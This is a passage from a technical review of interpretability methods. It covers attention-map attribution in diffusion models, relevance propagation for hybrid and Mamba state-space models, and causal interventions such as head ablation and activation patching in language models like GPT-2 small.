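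They avoided the usual attribution methods for two reasons. A gradient method would need a backward pass for every pixel through all the denoising steps. Removing or changing a word is hard to interpret, because even small changes to the prompt produced very different images in their pilot experiments. If deleting "hat" also moves the monkey, comparing the two images pixel by pixel won't show which pixels "hat" influenced.

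*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) refined the maps by averaging only the 30 of Stable Diffusion's 128 cross-attention heads that responded most to a chosen concept. On 100 images of animals, the overlap with masks from a segmentation model rose from 0.754 with DAAM to 0.777. The improvement is uncertain because the overlap with 40 heads was 0.741, slightly worse than DAAM, and the researchers chose the number of heads on the same kind of images that they used for the comparison. A more interesting example came from the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", for which the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The map for "mouse" highlighted only the animal when it was made from heads linked to animals, and only the device when it was made from heads linked to electronics.

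*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the attention maps at different denoising steps instead of averaging them. This comparison can show when two words compete for the same image region.

### Location and cause in generated images

These overlap scores measure how well a word's map locates an object, but they don't show that the word caused the object to appear. OVAM, a method that *BiasMap* (2025) uses to study social bias in generated images, can draw a map for a concept that wasn't in the prompt. It computes a key for the new word and compares it with the image's queries. If the prompt was "a car on a road", a map for "wheel" could highlight the wheels, although the word "wheel" had no part in producing the image. The same calculation gives the ordinary cross-attention map for words that were in the prompt, so a well-placed map isn't enough to establish cause for those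 words either.

Changing the maps during generation gives better evidence that they affect the image. *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) describes how replacing a model's cross-attention maps with maps from another model can control what it generates. The editing method Prompt-to-Prompt similarly replaces maps to preserve an image's layout when the text changes. Cross-attention therefore helps determine where things appear, but these results don't show how much a particular word contributed to them.

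Tang and colleagues used the editing technique to test adjectives. They kept all the cross-attention maps from the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed also became grey or wooden. The original map for "rusty" had covered much of the image, so in this case it correctly indicated that the adjective affected more than the shovel. But since the attention weights were the same in every version, the differences between the images must have come from the value vectors, which the maps don't show.

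The text encoder is a further complication because it mixes information between the prompt's tokens before cross-attention uses them. *Follow the Flow* (2025) tests this by encoding a whole prompt, masking some of the resulting vectors and generating an image from the rest. The encoder's vocabulary splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an". Only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican, so an attention map for "pe" or "an" would describe a vector that didn't carry the concept.

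Causal tests of these models usually change the prompt or the model's internal features and check the resulting image. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying text-to-image models, uses cross-attention for localisation and removes features to test their causal role. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) adds a concept to the prompt partway through generation and checks whether it appears in the finished image. When the concept was added at a step where this usually succeeded, its attention map was often clearer and more concentrated. The paper measures success from the images and uses the maps only as a qualitative addition.

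## Models that mix attention with convolutions or state-space layers

In a plain transformer, only attention moves information between positions. A hybrid model also moves it through convolutions or state-space layers, which have no attention weights to plot. DETR, for example, has a convolutional network before its encoder, and Conformer speech encoders have convolutions in every block. An attention map of such a model omits part of how the input affects the output, however well it combines the attention layers.

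### What a token represents after convolutions

A convolution computes each position's new vector from a small window of neighbouring positions. Each additional convolution widens the receptive field, the area of the image that a position can depend on. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has a receptive field of 427 × 427 pixels. It normally shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction, so a 512 × 512 pixel photograph becomes a 16 × 16 grid of tokens. On a heat map, each token covers 32 × 32 pixels, but a token near the centre can depend on an area almost 180 times as large, about 70% of the photograph.

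People enlarge the grid of attention weights to lay it over the photograph. The enlarged map has smooth transitions that the model never computed, and it puts all of a token's weight at the token's own location. If the evidence was a small spot near the edge of the token's receptive field, the map highlights the wrong place.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't need this enlargement, because it can continue backwards through the convolutions to the pixels. Suppose three pixels contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a token with a relevance of 4. An enlarged map would make them about equally bright, while the basic LRP rule gives them 3, 2 and −1. The γ-rule multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing the token's relevance in proportion. With γ = 0.25, the pixels receive 2.86, 1.90 and −0.76, which still add up to 4. Because the convolution windows overlap, a pixel's final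 relevance is the sum of its shares from all the tokens it contributed to.

The choice of propagation rule can matter a great deal. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on VMamba, an image model with convolutions and state-space layers. The γ-rule roughly doubled one LRP method's score in a removal test, from 1.89 to 3.85. VMamba has no attention layers, so the result shows only that convolutions need careful treatment.

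### A model that predicts from its evidence map

Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025), in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, built a hybrid that needs no separate attribution method. It grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, and self-attention mixes the vectors within windows of the grid. A final layer then gives every cell one score for each class. The scores for class c form an evidence map A_c, and the model averages the map to get the class score:

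score_c = (1/MN) Σ_ij A_c,ij

where the grid has M × N cells. A softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. During training, an extra penalty on the absolute values in the maps pushes most cells towards zero, which makes the maps sparse.

The researchers compared ResNet-50 with BagNet-33, a convolutional network with a receptive field of only 33 × 33 pixels. They tested both on grading diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) and age-related macular degeneration. In the table, κ measures agreement with the reference grades beyond what chance would produce. It is especially useful for retinopathy because 73% of the photographs show no disease.

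| Model | Retinopathy, accuracy | Retinopathy, κ | Macular degeneration, accuracy | Macular degeneration, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.811 | 0.708 | 0.763 | 0.900 |
| Swin (transformer with windowed attention) | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.914 |
| ResNet-50 alone | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.899 |
| BagNet-33 alone | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.882 |
| BagNet hybrid, no sparsity penalty | 0.860 | 0.838 | 0.768 | 0.895 |
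| BagNet hybrid, sparse | 0.853 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 0.905 |
| ResNet hybrid, sparse | 0.847 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.902 |

The hybrids performed about as well as the other models, so predicting from an evidence map reduced accuracy very little. To test localisation, the researchers used 81 photographs in which experts had outlined the lesions, and measured precision as the share of highlighted 33 × 33 patches that contained a lesion. The sparse BagNet hybrid had considerably higher precision than all the other models, including BagNet alone. The ResNet hybrid did worse, probably because of its large receptive field. The researchers also removed the highlighted patches and measured how much confidence fell. The sparse BagNet hybrid did best on this test for retinopathy, but the sparse ResNet hybrid did better for macular degeneration, which has larger lesions.

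The patch size suits BagNet, and a map can miss lesions without lowering its precision score. The study used Grad-CAM to make the maps for the ordinary vision transformer, so it doesn't show how the evidence maps compare with LRP or newer gradient-weighted attention maps.

The evidence map is also exact only for the final averaging step. In the BagNet hybrid, attention mixes cells within 10 × 10 windows before that step, so a cell's score may depend on a lesion several cells away. The softmax compares classes, so a cell with high scores for two neighbouring grades doesn't explain why the model predicted one rather than the other. Explaining the prediction would require subtracting one grade's map from the other's.

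### State-space layers as implicit attention

A state-space layer reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary called the state. In its simplest form,

h_t = a·h_(t−1) + b·x_t

y_t = c·h_t

where x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. The number a sets how much of the old state survives, b sets how much of the new input enters, and c sets how the output depends on the state. If the state starts at zero, we can substitute each step into the next and write every output as a weighted sum of the inputs. With a = 0.5 and b = c = 1, the weights are:

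| Output | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Weight of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

This table has the same form as the attention matrix of a model that can't see later tokens. With fixed values of a, b and c, though, the weights would be the same for every text. Mamba, the best-known model of this type, computes these values from the current token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that the weight of input j in output i is then

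α̃_ij = c_i · (a_(j+1) · … · a_i) · b_j

where the product in brackets is 1 if i = j. The weights now change with the text, as attention weights do.

Unlike softmax weights, these weights need not add up to one. The third row of the table adds up to 1.75. They can also be negative. If c₃ were −1, the row would be −0.25, −0.5 and −1. A layer can therefore subtract an input or ignore the whole sequence, which a softmax can't do. The weight between two tokens also depends on every token between them. If the third token sets a₃ to 0.1, the row becomes 0.05, 0.1 and 1. The third token has then erased most of the memory, but this appears in the map only as low weights for the two tokens before it.

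Drawing a heat map from these matrices requires choosing how to combine and scale them. Every channel (one entry of the vectors) has its own matrix, so a layer of a small vision Mamba has 384 matrices, while a layer of a similarly sized transformer has three attention heads. Averaging the matrices can make positive and negative weights cancel. For their heat maps, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf took absolute values and rescaled each matrix, which removes the signs and can make a nearly inactive column look important.

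### Adding the convolution and the gate

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf turned the matrices into explanations in three ways. They averaged them over layers, multiplied them across layers as in attention rollout, and adapted the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues. The third method, Mamba-Attribution, computes for each layer

β = I + (mean gradient ⊙ mean α̃)⁺

and multiplies the results across layers. Both means are over channels, and the gradient is that of the class score with respect to the block's output. Averaging before multiplying can create relevance from nothing. If one channel has a weight of 1 and a gradient of 0, and another has a weight of 0 and a gradient of 1, neither connects the input to the answer. The two averages are both 0.5, however, and their product is 0.25.

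The matrix α̃ also covers only part of a Mamba block. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens and an activation function rescales the result. After the recurrence, a gate computed from the input multiplies the output. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, included all of these steps:

H = G · α̃ · S · M

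where M is the convolution written as a matrix, and S and G are diagonal matrices with the scaling factors of the activation and the gate.

These steps can change which token ranks first. If the convolution replaces each input with half of itself plus half of the previous input, the third row of the earlier table changes from (0.25, 0.5, 1) to (0.375, 0.75, 0.5), so the second token has the largest weight instead of the third. A gate of 0.1 would then shrink the row to (0.0375, 0.075, 0.05), which keeps the order but makes the channel matter much less compared with others.

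The researchers compared both versions on a small vision Mamba. The removal columns give the area under the accuracy curve on ImageNet, and the last two columns give the overlap between the maps and object masks. All values are percentages.

| Method | Most relevant first, recurrence only | Most relevant first, full block | Least relevant first, recurrence only | Least relevant first, full block | Overlap, recurrence only | Overlap, full block |
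|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 17.3 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 58.5 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 | 54.2 | 62.5 |

Lower scores are better when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and higher scores are better in the other columns. Including the full block improved the results on every measure. With the recurrence alone, Mamba-Attribution was no better than rollout in the removal tests overall, since the gap between its two areas was 23.0 points, compared with 23.1 for rollout. With the full block, the gaps were 40.0 and 37.2 points.

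Leaving out the convolution reduced Mamba-Attribution's overlap from 62.5% to 50.6%, and leaving out the gate reduced it to 55.8%. Leaving out the activation made little difference. The convolution may increase overlap partly by smoothing the map, so the improvement in the removal tests is better evidence. On language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the gain from the full formulation was much smaller, about 0.02 on a test that restores the most relevant tokens first.

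Wolf and colleagues derived similar attention-like matrices for other recurrent layers, including those of RWKV and Griffin, which also combine a linear recurrence with a short filter and a gate. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives settings under which a gated linear recurrent network computes exactly the same function as attention without a softmax, and reports that training can produce such solutions.

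The full matrix H still treats the gates and memory factors as fixed, so it does not measure the effect a token has by erasing the state. It also omits the linear maps that mix channels.

### MambaLRP

Like attention weights, the weights in H show how strongly the layer reads each token, not what the token contributes to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives those contributions directly, and Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues extended it to Mamba in *MambaLRP* (2024). They began by multiplying each input by its gradient, found three places where relevance was no longer conserved, and wrote a rule for each.

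| Component | Why relevance isn't conserved | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, x · σ(x) | The gradient includes the change in σ(x) | Hold σ(x) constant |
| State-space recurrence | a, b and c also depend on the input | Hold a, b and c constant |
| Gate, a product of two factors | Each factor receives the full relevance | Give each factor half |

MambaLRP holds the recurrence's input-dependent parameters constant, as CP-LRP does with attention weights. At the gate, it splits relevance equally between the two factors multiplied there, as AttnLRP does for products.

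The next table shows the difference between the removal curves for the least and most relevant parts. Higher is better.

| Method | Mamba-2.8B, film reviews | Vision Mamba, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| Rollout of implicit attention | 0.45 | 2.43 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.34 | 2.68 |
| LRP without the three new rules | 0.82 | 2.55 |
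| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 4.72 |

Removing the recurrence rule had the largest effect, lowering the ImageNet score from 4.72 to 0.14. Removing only the gate rule lowered it to 4.02, and removing only the activation rule lowered it to 4.62. The comparison with implicit attention used only the older matrices, which omit the convolution and the gate, so it doesn't show whether MambaLRP beats Wolf and colleagues' full version.

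Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to check whether Mamba draws on distant text. They gave a 130-million-parameter model passages of up to 8,192 tokens and had it generate ten more tokens. The method assigned most of the relevance to the last few tokens, but some to tokens throughout the passage. When the model completed a sentence with an album's release year, 1972, the method gave high scores to earlier dates in the text.

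*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps with records of where people looked. The maps matched human gaze well on medical images but much less well on natural ones. This comparison tests the maps' plausibility, not their faithfulness. The study used a different explanation method for each type of model, so differences between the models may partly come from the methods.

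### MambaLIFT and the limits of conservation

Kakati and Puhan's method, MambaLIFT, also assigns credit to changes in the memory factors and other values that MambaLRP holds constant. It explains the difference between the class score for an image and the score for a reference, such as random noise. When two values that are multiplied together change, it divides their joint effect equally between them. Suppose a memory factor is 0.2 for the reference and 0.6 for the image, and the stored value is 5 for the reference and 10 for the image. Their product rises from 1 to 6. The change in the factor alone accounts for 0.4 × 5 = 2 of this rise, the change in the stored value alone for 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the two changes together for the remaining 2. MambaLIFT splits that remainder equally, so it credits 3 to the factor and 2 to the stored value.

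MambaLIFT's scores add up almost exactly to the difference they explain. MambaLRP's total on the smaller VMamba was off by a median of 31%, at least partly because constant terms in the network absorb relevance. MambaLIFT cancels these terms by subtracting the reference.

Kakati and Puhan compared MambaLIFT with MambaLRP on 1,000 ImageNet images that they had not used to choose settings. In a removal test that replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller VMamba model, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger one. When the researchers blurred the pixels instead, MambaLIFT's advantage nearly disappeared on both models. MambaLIFT also took at least 3 seconds per image on the smaller model, while MambaLRP took 0.06 seconds. The VMamba models had no output gate, so the results may not apply to the original Mamba design.

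The explanations depended heavily on the reference. In a version without the γ-rule, maps that used a black image as the reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with maps that used the average colour, although both added up correctly.

Kakati and Puhan then reset individual parts of a block to their reference values and compared the change in the class score with the relevance assigned to each part. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the content entering the state, −0.09 for the values that control the recurrence and −0.11 for the memory carried from earlier steps. With noise references, memory received 30% of the explained difference, yet resetting it throughout the network raised the class score. These results concern internal parts, not pixels, but they show that relevance scores can add up perfectly and still fail to predict the effect of changing one part.

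### Language models that interleave attention and recurrence

Some language models alternate attention with state-space or other recurrent layers. Jamba has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer, according to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025). This design mainly saves memory, because a transformer stores keys and values for all earlier tokens, while a state-space layer keeps a state of fixed size. At a context of 256,000 tokens, Jamba-1.5 needs 9 GB for stored keys and values, while a comparable transformer needs 80 GB.

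An attention map of Jamba covers only one in eight of the layers that mix tokens. The attention layers may still contribute more to an answer than their number suggests, because Somvanshi and colleagues report that attention retrieves exact information from a text better than state-space layers do.

Suppose a state-space layer with the earlier weights comes first, and an attention layer then gives the three positions weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Each position already contains earlier inputs, so the combined weight of the first input is

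0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.375.

The second input has a combined weight of 0.55 and the third 0.7. The three inputs' shares of the total are 23%, 34% and 43%, while the attention map shows 10%, 20% and 70%. Rollout could multiply the two kinds of matrices in this way, but its results can't be read as shares, as they usually are, when the state-space weights are negative.

Of these studies, the one by Wolf and colleagues came closest to testing an interleaved language model. They drew implicit attention matrices for RecurrentGemma-2B, which combines recurrent layers with local attention, but they left out its attention layers and did not measure how faithful the matrices were. The tests of Mamba-Attribution, MambaLRP and MambaLIFT all used models without interleaved attention, so their scores are not evidence that the methods work on a model like Jamba.

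LRP seems the easiest to extend, because it needs only a rule for each type of layer. One could use MambaLRP's rules in the recurrent layers and those of CP-LRP or AttnLRP in the attention layers. Leave-one-out scores and SHAP would need no new rules, since they only require running the model on altered inputs.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a test on Mamba that could help check the result. They hid a passkey in a long, repetitive text and asked a 2.8-billion-parameter model to retrieve it. The model can't reliably produce the passkey without using the tokens that contain it, so those tokens are a known reason for its answer. MambaLRP ranked them near the top at several context lengths. In an interleaved model, the passkey could travel through either kind of layer, so a method that follows only the attention layers might miss it.

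## Changing attention inside language models to see what it does

Attribution methods mostly run a model as usual and then calculate what each token contributed. A more direct test is to change the attention while the model is running and measure the effect on the output. Jain and Wallace did this in 2019 with adversarial weights, but their models had only one attention layer. In a language model, a change to one head also alters what every later layer receives, and the same information can take several routes. Researchers therefore use several kinds of intervention to answer different causal questions.

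### Blocking, silencing, shifting and swapping

| Operation | What the researcher changes | What a change in the output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | Sets the score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so the weight becomes zero | The model used that connection |
| Head ablation | Replaces a head's output with zeros or with its average over other prompts | The behaviour depends on that head |
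| Attention shifting | Adds a number to the scores of chosen tokens before the softmax | The amount of attention those tokens receive matters |
| Activation patching | Replaces a vector in one run with the same component's vector from another run | The vector carries information that differs between the runs and affects the output |
| Path patching | Does the same, but only for chosen later components | The information reaches the output by that route |

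A knockout removes one connection and also increases the attention paid to the remaining words. In the earlier example of "the cat slept", "slept" gave a weight of 0.09 to "the", 0.67 to "cat" and 0.24 to itself, and the head's output was (1.57, 1.82). If we block "cat", the softmax gives "the" 0.27 and "slept" 0.73, and the output becomes (2.69, 1.46). The first entry rises because more attention now goes to "the", even though "cat" had been adding 0.67 to that entry. After a knockout in one head, information can still pass between the same words through other heads and layers, which is why Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words in every layer of BERT.

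The results of ablating a head depend on what replaces its output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that replacing the output with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output. They instead used the head's average output across a set of reference prompts, which keeps whatever is constant across those prompts and removes what varies.

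### What a head reads and what it writes

A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it reads from, and the attention weights show the result. Its value matrix and output matrix (the head's part of the matrix that combines the heads' outputs) determine what it adds to the vector it updates. The attention weights contain no information about the value and output matrices.

Suppose two heads both give "Mary" a weight of 0.6. Before weighting, the first head's value and output matrices turn the vector at "Mary" into one that would raise the logit of "Mary" by 5, and the second head's matrices turn it into one that would lower the logit by 5. After weighting, the heads contribute +3 and −3, but their heat maps show the same weight on "Mary". Wang and colleagues found both kinds of head in a real model.

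### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

"Interpretability in the Wild" studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

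The researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on similar sentences with three unrelated names, then patched each head's output from those runs into the run on the original sentence, along the direct path to the logits. Few heads had a large effect. Three in the later layers had been raising Mary's logit relative to John's, and two had been lowering it.

At the last position, the three helpful heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, so Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy the name they attend to. To check this, they passed the vectors of various names through each head's value and output matrices. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The other two heads also attended to "Mary", but their output lowered its score. Someone looking only at attention maps would have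 thought all five heads supported "Mary".

The main groups of heads work together as follows.

| Heads | Active at | Read from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Mark the name as repeated and record where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Provide the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Last position | Second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
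| Name movers | Last position | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Last position | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |

The S-inhibition heads show that an attention map can mislead. They give the second "John" an average weight of 0.51, but they mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name. They can do this without attending to the first "John" because earlier heads have already written its position into the vector at the second. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by patching the earlier heads' outputs. Altering the position information had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8%.

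When the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with average values, the 26 heads of the full circuit preserved 87% of Mary's lead. The researchers left the feed-forward blocks intact, and the model failed the task without the blocks after the first layer, so the circuit explains only attention's part in the task.

This explanation helped predict an error. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

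### Backup heads, unnatural activations and other prompts

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, Mary's lead fell by only 5%. Eight other heads compensated, including some that had behaved quite differently before. The researchers suspect that models learn to compensate this way because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a head contributed nothing in the original run. Leave-one-out scores have the same problem with redundant words.

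Backup heads also make it hard to know whether a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, while the larger circuit that includes them was off by 0.46. Reproducing the output is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing. A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The larger circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead.

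Interventions can also create activations that never occur naturally. If a head outputs 1 for half of all sentences and −1 for the rest, replacing its output with the average gives later layers a 0, which they have never received from it. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes work by Makelov and colleagues showing that patching part of a vector can change the answer through a normally dormant route. In such cases, the effect shows what the model can do with the altered vector, which may not be what it did with the original.

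Finally, a circuit is specific to the set of prompts used to find it. In the sentences that repeated both names, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that the original analysis doesn't cover. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the name task is 79.7%. That figure may use a stricter criterion than the 99.3%, which requires only that "Mary" rank above "John", but an average over successful sentences still may not explain the failures.

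### Moving attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention across a whole model. Attention weakens with distance. In GPT-2, the average weight on a token 50 positions back was about 90% lower than on one 5 positions back. The researchers asked whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay information across this gap, and whether more attention to them would help. They used

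A′ = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)

where B is a constant of up to 2 for these function tokens and 0 for all others, in every head and layer.

With the largest constant, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The paper reports these as increases of 16% and 24%, which are relative to the small starting values. The increases are modest for such a large constant. If function tokens had 30% of a row's attention, it would raise their share to 76%.

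The extra attention did not significantly improve GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. LLaMA-3.2-3B did worse by up to 5 percentage points, though this result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse beyond that, so the net effect was near zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it.

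This evidence is limited because the paper checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens. It also reports the results as changes in "degradation", which it defines as the decline in attention with distance, so it is unclear how directly the results measure the models' predictions. Applying a constant to every head may also strengthen useless connections while weakening useful ones. The result is evidence against average attention to a class of words as a cause, but not against the attention of particular heads, such as the name movers.

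A second experiment did measure predictions, and found that inserting commas near clause boundaries lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens later by 0.007 in GPT-2, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. Dangal and Shakya argue that a new comma helps because it adds a hidden state in which the model can gather context, whereas shifting attention only changes how much the model reads from existing states. However, they inserted the content words at random positions, so some of the difference may come from placement.

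They also had models retrieve a fact from among distractors, and they write that the results contradicted the prediction based on the decline in attention. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%, but this difference fits the prediction because OPT's attention had declined less. Both models did better at longer distances, where attention was weaker. This supports their view better, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

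### Attention to a forbidden word

Language models sometimes use a word right after being told not to. One possible explanation is that the instruction draws the model's attention to the word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". The instruction named the expected answer and told the model not to use it.

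The table covers prompts for which the model, without the instruction, would have given the forbidden word with at least 80% probability. It shows attention from the position where the answer begins, averaged over heads and layers.

| Attention to | 438 failures | 465 successes |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

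Across all prompts, the forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't seem to explain the failures. The first version of the paper left out the rate for successes. Rana corrected this and several other errors in a later version.

The attention weights were nearly the same in successes and failures, but the layers' outputs differed in ways that a map of the weights doesn't show. In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. The feed-forward block raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures.

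Rana then patched the vector at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction, one layer at a time. Patching any of the first 18 layers had almost no effect, since later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. Patching the last layer necessarily restores the answer the model gives without the instruction. This raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 in successes and lowered it by about 0.14 in failures. The drop in failures means that naming the word had made it more likely on average in this sample. Patching only one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10.

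In the study, average attention to the forbidden word doesn't distinguish failures from successes, but this attention could still affect the answer. The model may need to attend to the word both to avoid it and to be primed by it, and an average over all heads could hide a difference in a few of them. Blocking attention from the answer to the forbidden word would test for an effect directly, but Rana leaves such knockouts to future work.

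### Whether a head's role carries over to another prompt

Suppose that ablating a head harms a model's arithmetic, and that one can tell from the head's output whether the prompt asks for addition or subtraction. It is natural to conclude that the head selects the operation. Quirke tested such claims in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. There were four tests:

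- Necessity: does ablating the head harm this task more than others?
- Decodability: can a simple classifier identify the task from the head's output?
- Reversal: after ablation, does restoring the head's original output repair the damage?
- Transfer: does moving the output into another prompt make the model carry out the first prompt's operation?

One set of five heads in Qwen did well on the first three tests. Ablating them cut the probability of the right answer to time problems to about 15% of its original value. Restoring the most important head at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the patch had moved something general about the prompt rather than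 addition itself.

| Model and task | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

None of the tested heads passed the transfer test. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it might have missed a real effect. To check the test's sensitivity, Quirke used a vector already known to represent a task. Adding the vector to an ambiguous prompt raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%, but the vector couldn't override a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite. The failed transfers also had to override an explicit request, so the heads may still carry a reusable operation, but passing the first three tests isn't enough to establish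 that they do.

The evidence for the position signal in GPT-2 small is stronger in this respect, because Wang and colleagues moved activations between sentences and used a matched control in which the names changed but their positions didn't.

### Finding the components that matter

Before testing a head's role, researchers have to find the heads worth testing. Intervening on components one at a time requires a separate model run for each, and it can miss components whose role others take over when they are changed. Testing every combination is impossible, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone form 2¹⁴⁴ sets. Gradient methods estimate all the individual effects in one backward pass, but a gradient-based estimate may differ from the effect of actually replacing a component's output. A third approach trains a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving the model's answer. This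 accounts for combinations, but training can be unstable, and researchers need to train a separate mask for each circuit size.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a single ranking for all sizes. Each component H has a score s_H. At every training step, the method picks a random number k of components to keep and computes

α_H = σ(s_H + c_k)

where σ squashes numbers to between 0 and 1, and c_k is chosen so that the values of α add up to k. Each component then outputs a mixture of α parts of its normal value and 1 − α parts of its value on a contrasting prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the values of α are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. Larger circuits therefore contain the smaller ones, like Russian dolls.

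On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes the name task, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The score is roughly the average share of the full model's logit difference that remains as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the components to all of them. An average of 5.6 means the selected circuits often favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers, can produce this result, so a high score doesn't mean that a circuit describes the model well. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit. They added a second measure based only on whether the right answer still scores higher than the alternative, with more weight on small circuits. On that measure, their method was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on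 the type of component.

In the same comparison, the weaker gradient methods, which need less computation, ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did but gave different results for feed-forward blocks. One-at-a-time interventions and AttnLRP were among the methods that matched Matryoshka attribution more closely overall. A simple gradient method may therefore be good enough for choosing which heads to examine, but it is less reliable for judging how much heads matter compared with the rest of the network.

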